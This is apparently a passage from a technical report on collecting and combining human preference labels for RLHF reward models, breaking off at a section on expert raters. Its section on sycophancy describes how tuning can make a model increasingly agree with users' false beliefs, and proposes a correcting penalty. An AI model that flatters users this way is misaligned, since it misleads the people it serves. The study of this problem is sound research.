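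People can stay consistent for much longer on some tasks. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024), graders marked the same students' work twice, about ten weeks apart. The instructor's agreement with their own earlier marks was 0.82 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Four undergraduate graders were less consistent, with 95% intervals from 0.46–0.68 for the lowest to 0.67–0.82 for the highest. But a statistics answer can be right or wrong, so graders have a fixed standard to judge by.

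Rewording the item tests whether a rater responds to its meaning or to particular words. The two versions must ask for the same thing, as "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" do. "Is this response accurate and complete?" is not a fair rewording of "Is this response accurate?" because it adds a criterion. Reversing the order of two responses shows whether the rater favours a position on the screen. A rater who always picks the response on the left will appear perfectly consistent if the order stays the same, but will contradict every earlier choice when it is reversed.

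A designer can compare a rater's answers to related items. For example, a rater who objects when an assistant refuses to joke about one politician should usually object when it refuses to joke about a rival. A designer can also ask about the same material in two ways. In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), people scored arguments one at a time and also chose between them in pairs. The argument with the higher score was chosen in 75% of the pairs, and in 84% when the scores differed by more than 0.5. These figures combine several people's answers, so they show that groups were fairly consistent but don't establish that each person was.

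None of these checks catches a rater who consistently misunderstands the question. Suppose the designer uses "helpful" to mean that the user can act on the response, but a rater takes it to mean that the response contains a lot of information. The rater will pick the more informative response today and next week, whether it appears on the left or the right, and even if the designer changes "helpful" to "useful". Their answers to related items will be consistent too. The rater has a real and stable preference for informative responses, but the designer wanted to know which response the user can act on.

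Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing statistically whether groups of raters treat particular items differently. A cheaper method is to include pairs in which one response is better under one meaning and the other is better under the other meaning. For a user locked out of their flat, one response could explain in detail how locks work and the other could say whom to call. A rater who keeps choosing responses like the explanation of locks probably has the other meaning in mind.

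### Conflicting scores in two datasets

To see how common unstable answers are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for similar items that the same person had scored. In one, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people in many countries chatted with 21 models. In the other, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a conflict when one person's scores for two similar items differed by at least 15 points, and found conflicts in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

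Many of these conflicts are not inconsistencies. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored different text and may have had a good reason to give different scores.

The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to score the two prompts differently in four of those seven, which account for 392 of the 673 pairs of scores. For instance, they thought that asking which personal details a school records about its pupils was more intrusive than asking how it records grades. According to the classification in the paper's appendix, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher in about 106 cases, as the researchers expected. So about 106 of the 240 supposed conflicts are answers that the researchers count as correct elsewhere in the paper.

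Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%. Their check on the result uses the same similarity threshold but reports 24,138 conflicts among 43,933 pairs, or 55%. The larger set may include pairs of different responses to the same prompt. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four responses to each opening message would give six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 in total. If the set does include such pairs, much of the 55% is just raters judging one response to be better than another.

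The best evidence in the study comes from three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. Of 281 pairs of scores, 47 (17%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. This is a lot of instability on a serious question, but it doesn't show that the wording caused it. Nobody scored the identical prompt twice, so we don't know how much the scores would have varied without rewording. One pair also wasn't quite equivalent, since both prompts asked how to find weaknesses in an app but only one added "without exploiting them".

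### Did the raters have no opinion?

To explain the conflicts, Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, response and model were all the same. They classified 25 as showing no real attitude, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement faults and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% figure for non-attitudes is a share of the 44 conflicting cases, not of all preference labels, because the researchers left out every identical item that a person had scored consistently. The 44 cases may not be separate, either. Three scores for one greeting make three conflicting pairs (10 and 50, 10 and 100, 50 and 100), so that greeting alone could account for three of the 44.

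The categories also depend on the researchers' judgement, because they assigned a case to "no real attitude" mainly if they couldn't think of a plausible preference about such content. They couldn't think of one for greetings and thanks, so they put all 18 conflicts about generic content in that category. They present the close match between content and category as support for their scheme, but their way of classifying cases makes such a match likely. They acknowledge that other researchers might have classified borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can look the same.

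PRISM's design suggests simpler explanations. People saw up to four responses to their opening message side by side and rated each on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without showing a number. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may seem fine beside a broken response and dull beside a warm one, so a person could give it 100 one time and 10 another. If its rank also changed because the other responses were different, the preference labels would still be sound.

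Some of the conflicts may come from scores given on the same occasion. After the opening message, both responses on screen came from the same model, which could write the same thing twice. One person gave 100 and 50 to identical replies that mentioned their earlier conversation about investing, and a reply this specific is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. The person may have rated one copy and left the other slider in the middle. Four of the nine PRISM conflicts that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples include a score of exactly 50. An untouched slider would be a measurement fault, which a designer can fix by requiring people to move every slider.

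The study does establish that people sometimes give very different scores to the same text, but not how often they do so or why.

### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. To measure each rater's inconsistency, they grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

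inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / variance expected for the same number of that rater's scores picked at random

An inconsistency value near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. The researchers take a low value as a sign of stable preferences. But Li and colleagues built PluriHarms to include prompts at every level of harm, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who scores an innocent privacy prompt 10, a doubtful one 50 and a dangerous one 95 will seem less consistent than someone who gives all three about 90. This may partly explain why the raters measured as more consistent also gave higher harm scores on average (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and mean score).

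The 18.6% also appears to combine the effects of two different filters. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took the majority verdict, with a score of 50 as the boundary. Compared with draws from all the raters, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of 150 prompts (11%), and removing the more consistent half changed it for 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or about 18.7%.

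Even 11% is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would have changed if the researchers had removed a random half of the raters. Many PluriHarms prompts are borderline by design, so any change in the group can push an average from 49 to 51. The 13-point shift in mean ratings that the abstract attributes to filtering is the difference between the two halves, so removing one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

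The study does not show that the new verdicts are better. Showing this would require an independent standard, such as expert judgements of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. If the labels are meant to represent public opinion, filtering could make them worse, because it removes the people who gave lower harm scores.

The researchers also tried to predict inconsistency from age, education, politics, personality and other traits, and found almost no relationship. The flaws in the measure also make this result less certain, but it gives designers no reason to think they can avoid unstable answers by recruiting particular kinds of people.

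### Reasons for choices that raters didn't make

One possible test of whether raters have real preferences is whether they notice when someone gets those preferences wrong. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and some explained why they had chosen it. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

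Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with preference labels. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four of these pages showed the response the worker had rejected. In 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), the worker didn't object.

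Wu then had AI models sort the written reasons, and checked the results by hand.

| What the worker wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave a reason that fitted the response they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Gave a vague reason such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, a worker chose a response that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a response claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

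The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Many remembered what they had liked about their real choice and wrote that down. Two in five workers showed some awareness of the swaps, either at the time or in a questionnaire afterwards. Nine of them described the trick in the questionnaire but hadn't objected to any swap. Some may have noticed a mistake and thought it wasn't worth mentioning. The two responses were also sometimes similar, since Wu only required them to differ by about a tenth of their text.

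The experiment suggests that raters invent some of their reasons after choosing, so a written explanation doesn't prove that a label is correct. A confirmation page also won't reliably catch a software fault that records the wrong button, because raters may accept the wrong response as theirs. Testing the recording with dummy choices before collection starts is safer. Reasons are more useful if raters give them while both responses are still on the screen and mark the sentence that decided their choice. If the marked sentence is in the rejected response, somebody can check whether the rater was pointing out a fault or the label is wrong.

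The experiment does not show that the original choices were wrong. The software recorded each choice before the swap, so the swap couldn't affect it. A rater can make a sound choice and then fail to notice that someone has changed it, just as a shopper can pick the right jam and not notice that the cashier has packed another. Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again, and lists this as future work. (The paper also tests AI judges and trains reward models on deliberately reversed labels.)

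Wu also found that the workers' choices matched the existing labels in Anthropic's data only 56% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the workers and the original labellers were different people, so unstable answers and differences in taste could both have contributed to the disagreement.

### Tired and distressed raters

Raters may also answer differently because their condition has changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to look for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They focus mainly on distress from reading about abuse, self-harm or violence, and suggest that raters under lasting strain will come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval.

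They argue that if a fraction f of the labels come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting response by δ, the overall rate rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a comforting response that would have won half the time wins 53% of the time. Averaging the labels won't remove this bias, and checking agreement between raters may not reveal it if the raters share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material.

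The paper contains no data from raters, and the numbers in its calculations are illustrative. The evidence that such work causes strain comes mostly from content moderators, who remove harmful posts, rather than from people who compare chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study that would measure how comforting the responses of three versions of a public model are, but they acknowledge that it can't show whether raters' distress was the cause. Testing their most direct prediction, that a rater's preference for comforting responses grows with exposure to distressing material, would require records that only developers and their suppliers have.

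Evidence about ordinary tiredness is limited. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and all three increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Boredom could explain both changes, but the faster pace could also come from practice. They spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about, so speed alone is a poor way to find bad labels.

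A designer can test for tiredness by showing each rater some pairs twice, once near the start of one session and once near the end of another, with half of the pairs appearing near the end first. If raters choose the longer or more comforting response more often near the end, differences between the pairs can't be the cause. The designer could also repeat pairs before and after a block of distressing material. If the answers change, shorter sessions and more breaks would be sensible. Raters who read distressing material should have breaks and support whatever the result.

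### A low-cost protocol

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that repeats make up 5–8% of each rater's items, and that a pair return only after at least 20 other items, preferably in a different session. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to find someone who answers everything at random but too few to compare ordinary raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 16 of 20 repeats, the 95% interval for their rate of consistent answers runs from roughly 60% to nearly 100%. Pooling all raters' repeats for one type of question gives a better basis for the main decision.

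The designer should pick the repeats at random from pairs the rater has already judged, since repeating only easy or only difficult pairs would distort the result. Half of the repeats should show the responses in the opposite order. The designer can tell raters that some pairs will repeat, but should not say which. The designer should also decide in advance what result would stop data collection.

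In an invented example, 20 raters each judge 500 pairs at $0.50 a pair, for a total of $5,000. Thirty repeats per rater add 600 judgements and $300, or 6%. There are 200 repeats for each of three types of question, and raters have to choose one of the two responses. For each type, the designer calculates a 95% interval for the share of repeats on which raters give the same answer as before. The designer pauses the type if the whole interval is below 70%, continues if it is entirely above 70%, and otherwise adds repeats.

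| Question | Same response chosen again | 95% interval | Implied consistency | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which summary of a letter is more complete? | 172 of 200 (86%) | 81–91% | 92% | Continue |
| Which reply to a complaint is warmer? | 150 of 200 (75%) | 69–81% | 85% | Add 200 repeats |
| Which political answer is more neutral? | 116 of 200 (58%) | 51–65% | 70% | Pause |

Implied consistency is how often a rater would pick their own favourite if they had one in every pair and were equally consistent about all of them:

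implied consistency = (1 + √(2 × repeat agreement − 1)) / 2

The 70% limit for repeat agreement corresponds to a consistency of about 82%, so nearly one label in five goes against the rater's usual choice. A project that collects several labels per pair could accept a lower limit, and a higher limit might be better for a project that collects only one.

If the second 200 repeats about warmth also give 75%, the interval narrows to 71–79% and warmth labelling can continue. The intervals are slightly too narrow because each rater supplies several repeats.

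The 58% for neutrality could mean that raters have a weak preference in every pair, or that they have a firm preference in 16% of pairs and none in the rest (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58). Asking raters how strong each preference is can help separate these two cases. If "much better" choices are stable and "slightly better" ones look random, the designer can keep the former and treat the latter as ties.

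Before restarting, the designer should look for a cause. Suppose raters chose the same response on 62 of 100 repeats in the original order and 54 of 100 in the reverse order. Position might matter a little, but a gap of eight points could easily be chance, and even 62% is low. The designer then asks ten raters what "neutral" means. Some say that both parties should get equal space, others that the answer should stick to the facts, and several say it depends on the topic. A narrower question, such as "Which answer makes it harder to tell whom the writer would vote for?", might work better. The designer should try it on 200 new repeats and resume collection only if it passes. If it fails too, the designer needs either many raters per pair or another kind of judge.

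Individual raters' results need more caution because each rater had only 30 repeats. Over all three questions, raters chose the same response on 438 of 600 repeats, or 73%. Even if all 20 raters were equally consistent, one or two would probably score 60% or less by chance. A low score is therefore a reason to read that rater's work or give them more repeats before deciding whether to dismiss them. The designer should also check whether removing the least consistent raters would change the average verdict, as it did in PluriHarms, and if so, be able to explain why the new verdict is better.

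Showing a rater the same pair twice doesn't remove the need for pairs with a known right answer, because a biased rater can be perfectly consistent. The designer should publish the repeat results with the dataset, because nobody can later work out a rater's consistency from single labels.

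## Combining labels and training the reward model

A developer who collects several labels for each pair usually keeps the majority choice and discards the rest. How much information this loses depends on why the outvoted raters disagreed.

### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for serious disagreement between raters in two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned these scores into preferences for about 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as disputed if raters favoured different responses and at least one of the preferences was strong. Raters disputed 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had a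 rater who strongly preferred it.

The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. The table shows eight of them. A dispute could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of the dispute | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or a silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
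| Format | Numbered points or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Two ways of pretending to be a database server | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | A technical or a simple account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Errors | False statements or broken output | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Whether to suggest ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
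| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |

The other two categories cover disputes over whether to refuse and disputes over which of two refusals is better. The latter made up 20% of disputes in MultiPref.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want rather than from mistakes. The examples support this, but the method probably overstates the share that do. Nearly any two chatbot responses differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a cause will find one even if a rater made a mistake. Raters often contradict their own earlier choices, but nobody asked these raters to judge the pairs again. The researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

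### How reward models treat disputed pairs

When raters dispute which of two responses is better, a reward model should ideally give the two similar scores, so that tuning doesn't push the policy strongly towards either. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict the raters' combined score for each response in HelpSteer2. The model's scores for the two responses in a pair differed by 1.57 points on average when the raters had agreed on a winner, and by 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie. The average difference was 1.22 for disputed pairs, about halfway between, and 1.34 for pairs with strong preferences on both sides.

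Training on every rater's label instead of only the majority's made a Bradley-Terry model less confident. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed on a winner, the average probability it gave the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. That probability also fell on pairs that raters agreed were ties, from 66% to 58%, and the size of the gap between the two responses' scores still couldn't be used to identify the pairs raters had disagreed about.

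### What a single score does with different preferences

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied, or the user the rater imagined, as in the coffee example. The paper proves that ordinary preference learning uses a voting rule called the Borda count to combine choices made in different hidden contexts.

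In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that each voter ranks lower. For responses, it amounts to the average share of raters who prefer a response to each alternative. Training raises a response's score when the reward model predicts too few wins for that response and lowers the score when the model predicts too many. The score settles when the predicted and actual average win rates match, so a response with a higher average win rate gets a higher score.

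The result can be surprising even with three responses. Suppose students ask how to pay for college. Response A explains a grant that 60% of them can get, response B gives general advice on budgeting, and response C links to an official website. The table shows how much each response is worth to each group. The values come from the researchers' proof, but the responses are invented.

| | 60% of raters | 30% of raters | 10% of raters | Average value | Average win rate | Reward |
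|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the grant | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.03 |
| B: budgeting | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% | 1.17 |
| C: the link | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% | 0 |

Of three responses, A has the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to B and 60% prefer it to C. But 90% of raters prefer B to C, which raises B's average win rate above A's. If C's reward is fixed at zero, Bradley-Terry training gives A a reward of 1.03 and B a reward of 1.17. The reward model then predicts that 46% of raters prefer A to B, although the true figure is 60%.

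Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that the Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others dislike. This may suit a general assistant, but it can make answers bland.

The outcome also depends on which responses the developer includes. If the developer adds two near-copies of B, and raters choose between the copies at random, B's average win rate falls to 57.5% (it wins 40% against A, 50% against each copy and 90% against C). A still wins 60% and now comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone has to decide how similar two responses must be to count as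 close.

Taking the majority label for each pair before training changes the voting rule. The ranking then depends on how many other responses each response beats by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real projects differ from this in ways that can affect the result. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows the majority on each pair if a single rater labels each comparison. A real reward model also uses the same parameters for all responses, so improving its fit to some comparisons can worsen its fit to others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can give the lower score to a response that every rater preferred.

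Raters can also gain influence by lying. If just over a sixth of A's supporters in the college example falsely chose C over B, B's average win rate would drop below 60% and A would get the highest reward. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but people rating a public chatbot might do so if they care how it answers political questions.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response. In one version, the model outputs an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

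P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread suggests that the response's value depends on something the model can't see.

They tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's 2022 data. Which criterion applied could usually be inferred from the prompt, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite one. They then checked how often a reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. A distributional model did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked responses by their average scores, but 13.4% of the time when it ranked them by a pessimistic score that each response should exceed 99% of the time. With the pessimistic score, its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%,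 compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

So the improvement came from using the predicted spread to be cautious. Caution makes sense when one criterion is safety, but it can be harmful when raters have different needs. In the college example, the pessimistic score would be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the policy would learn to send everyone to the website. The experiment tested only reward models and did not tune a policy.

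Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using ties and the strength of each preference. Their version predicted choices about as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Given a random strongly disputed pair and a random agreed pair, it identified the disputed one 62% of the time in MultiPref and 58% in HelpSteer2. Another distributional model reached 65% in HelpSteer2. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The distributional models could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more raters, but they would miss too many disputes to replace them.

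No method can fully recover raters' preferences from their choices alone. Suppose B is worth 3 points more than A to half of the raters and 1 point less to the other half. In a second population, B is worth 1 point more to half of the raters and 3 points less to the rest. B is better on average in the first population and worse in the second, but raters split evenly in both. Asking raters how strong each preference is would help. Halpern and colleagues also report that two comparisons from each rater can reveal the mix of preferences under certain assumptions, whereas one comparison cannot.

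### Errors that survive a vote

When a question has a right answer and raters share a stereotype, majority voting removes some mistakes and makes others more likely. If raters make independent mistakes and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78.4% of the time. Suppose instead that a stereotype makes each rater right only 20% of the time on a fifth of the items, while each is right 82.5% of the time on the rest. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.825), but adding raters helps much less.

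| Raters per item | Accuracy with independent mistakes | Accuracy with a shared stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 75.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 79.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

A majority vote of three raters is right on only 10.4% of the stereotyped items, about half as often as a single rater. In general, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of items on which each voter is wrong more often than right (Aksu, 2026, *Odds Law*).

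High agreement between raters does not rule out a shared stereotype. Two raters agree on 68% of the stereotyped items and 71% of the others, compared with 58% if they are right 70% of the time on every item. The stereotype is therefore associated with higher agreement. It also makes unanimous verdicts less reliable, since three raters who agree are wrong 19% of the time, compared with 7% when their mistakes are independent.

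In principle, a developer who knows that raters are right only 20% of the time on certain items can reverse their answers and be right 80% of the time. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) shows more generally that a vote weighted by raters' known skill works under weaker conditions than a simple majority. But the developer needs pairs with known right answers to find those items. Once they are found, it is usually better to supply the missing context or ask different people than to keep reversing the raters' answers.

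### What reversed labels do to a reward model

To test how much damage wrong labels do, Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data before training. A program chose most of these artificial errors at random. The experiment used about 160,000 training pairs and two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. On test pairs with their original labels, Wu measured each model's margin, the average amount by which it scores the preferred response above the rejected one.

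Reversing 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, while the larger model's margin halved at 32.6%. Accuracy hardly changed when few labels were reversed. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. When half of the labels were reversed, accuracy fell to chance because the labels contained no information about the original preferences.

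Random label errors can shrink the margin between two responses without changing which one is ahead. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one response, which implies a reward gap of 2.2 under the Bradley-Terry model. If 16.3% of labels are reversed at random, the share falls to 77% and the gap to 1.2. The policy would then learn more slowly from the comparison but still move in the right direction.

Although accuracy fell only slightly, reversing 10% of labels changed which response the smaller model ranked higher in about 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out and a developer who checked only overall accuracy would not notice them.

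Errors on close pairs did the most damage. In two further tests, Wu reversed the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps or the 30% with the smallest. The smaller reward model's choices then differed from those of a model trained on the original labels on 23% of test pairs in the first test and 40% in the second. Mistakes on close pairs may do more harm than obvious ones because fewer similar examples contradict them. Raters probably also make more mistakes on close pairs, so reversing labels at random may understate the harm from rater errors.

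Wu also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The model trained with half of the labels reversed chose responses that were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

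These results don't show how a stereotype among raters would affect the reward model. Random reversals only weaken the preference the model learns, whereas a stereotype leads it to learn a different one. If the same raters also label the test data, learning the stereotype won't lower the model's measured accuracy and may even raise it.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* how a small bias in the labels can become a much larger one in the policy. In the idealised version of RLHF, tuning multiplies the probability of each response by exp(strength × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The strength is high when the developer sets a low penalty for drifting from the starting model. Any trait that tends to go with high rewards becomes more common, whether or not the developer wanted it.

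For weak optimisation, the size of the change is simple:

change in a behaviour ≈ strength × covariance between the behaviour and the reward

The covariance, measured over the starting model's responses, is positive if responses that show the behaviour tend to get higher rewards. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the covariance equals p(1 − p) × gap, where p is the starting rate and the gap is the average reward of responses with the behaviour minus the average reward of those without it.

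Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and agreeing responses get 0.5 more reward on average. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.105, so agreement rises by about 10.5 percentage points per unit of strength. Because of the factor p(1 − p), tuning has little effect on a behaviour the model almost never shows.

A model can learn to agree almost every time even if raters aren't strongly biased towards agreement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 appears if 62% of raters prefer the agreeing response. If all agreeing responses have the same reward and all others have a reward 0.5 lower, the exact formula gives an agreement rate of 41% at a strength of 1, 76% at 4 and 98% at 10.

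The average reward gap between agreeing responses and their alternatives depends on the size of the majority in each pair, as well as on how often the agreeing response wins. Suppose 60% of raters favour the agreeing response in nine pairs, but only 1% do in a tenth, where agreeing is dangerous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing response's reward is about 0.09 lower on average. Tuning would slightly reduce agreement at first, even though most raters favoured it in nine of the ten pairs. The effect of strong optimisation is harder to predict, because a few responses with very high rewards can outweigh the average.

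To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a false belief or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored all 128 with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses raised the share that agreed with the user on these prompts and lowered it on the rest.

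Raters can favour agreement because they like a supportive tone, as several experiments suggest, or because they hold the same false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that the effect of shared false beliefs is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Anthropic's raters did in 2022. The conjecture gives a developer some reason to have other people label factual prompts, although they know less about what the user needs.

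### A correction and what it costs

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops tuning from raising the rate of agreement, and prove that the resulting policy is as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In the simplified example, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the gap exactly and keeps agreement at 30%.

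It stays at 30% because the method prevents an increase without reducing the existing level. The method also needs a program that recognises agreement during training and detects when the user's belief is false. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response leaves out facts that count against the user. If the program misses such cases, the policy can learn to agree in ways that escape the penalty. The researchers did not train a policy with their correction, so nobody knows how much of RLHF's general benefit it would preserve. They cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced agreement when a reward model chose the best of several responses.

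The same reasoning applies to other biases, such as raters slightly favouring longer answers or mainstream English. A developer can measure p and the reward gap before tuning and estimate how far the behaviour will spread. This takes much less work than tuning a policy and discovering the problem afterwards.

### Choosing how to combine labels

Suppose three of five raters prefer response A and two prefer response B. The developer has five main options.

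| Method | What happens to the 3–2 split | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | A wins, just as it would after a 5–0 vote | The question has a right answer, and most raters get it right |
| Soft label | A gets 60%, which implies a reward gap of 0.41 | Disagreement carries information about opinions or close calls |
| Rater weights | B wins if its two supporters are each right 80% of the time and A's three are each right 60% of the time | The developer has measured accuracy on this type of question |
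| Distribution of scores | The model learns an average and a spread for each response | Many pairs have several labels, and the developer has a use for the spread |
| Dropping the pair | Neither response gains from it | The question is faulty, or no answer could be trusted |

The first decision is whether to treat disagreement as error or information, which depends on the raters' job. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. They describe a study in which researchers worked hard to make raters agree about television violence, and the raters ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series, which few viewers would do.

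Soft labels are a good default for subjective questions because they keep the difference between a close vote and a clear one. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared them with majority labels for finding arguments that leave a premise unstated. The model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, where raters disagreed most, with soft labels and 60.8% with majority labels. The training method also differed, so the labels may not explain the whole gain. Soft labels don't reliably teach a model where people disagree. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found that models trained on soft labels only weakly indicated which comments raters had disputed.

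With only two or three labels per pair, a soft label is a rough estimate, since a 2–1 vote could come from a population that is split 50–50 or 90–10. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that when there were few votes, models did better if they trained on the individual votes in turn instead of the average. The two methods did equally well when there were many votes. The experiments used photographs of objects, so a developer should test this on preference data before relying on it.

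Weighting raters by reliability requires an outside measure of accuracy. If most raters share a stereotype and a developer estimates reliability from agreement with the majority, the few who don't share it will look unreliable and lose influence on the items where they are right. Weights also give some raters' views more influence than others', which is hard to justify when the labels are meant to measure opinion.

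Dropping disputed pairs changes what the data covers. It removes many of the cases where users want different lengths or formats, but the reward model will still have to score such responses in training. In the stereotype example, keeping only unanimous items would preserve 52% of the stereotyped ones, nearly all with the wrong label. It makes more sense to drop a pair because of a known fault, such as a prompt that nobody could understand.

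The developer can later change how labels are combined only if the individual labels still exist. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 because the datasets' creators had kept each rater's answers, although the public versions contained only combined labels. The public version of HelpSteer2 had also left out the pairs with the most disagreement. A dataset should therefore include every vote, with an anonymous code for each rater, alongside any combined label.

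## Using experts, written rules or AI judges instead

Combining raters' labels can't supply knowledge that none of them had. When untrained raters can't judge a question, a developer can pay experts, break the judgement into written criteria, or ask an AI model to judge. People still have to choose the experts, write and weight the criteria, or check whether the AI judge is right.

### How often do experts agree?

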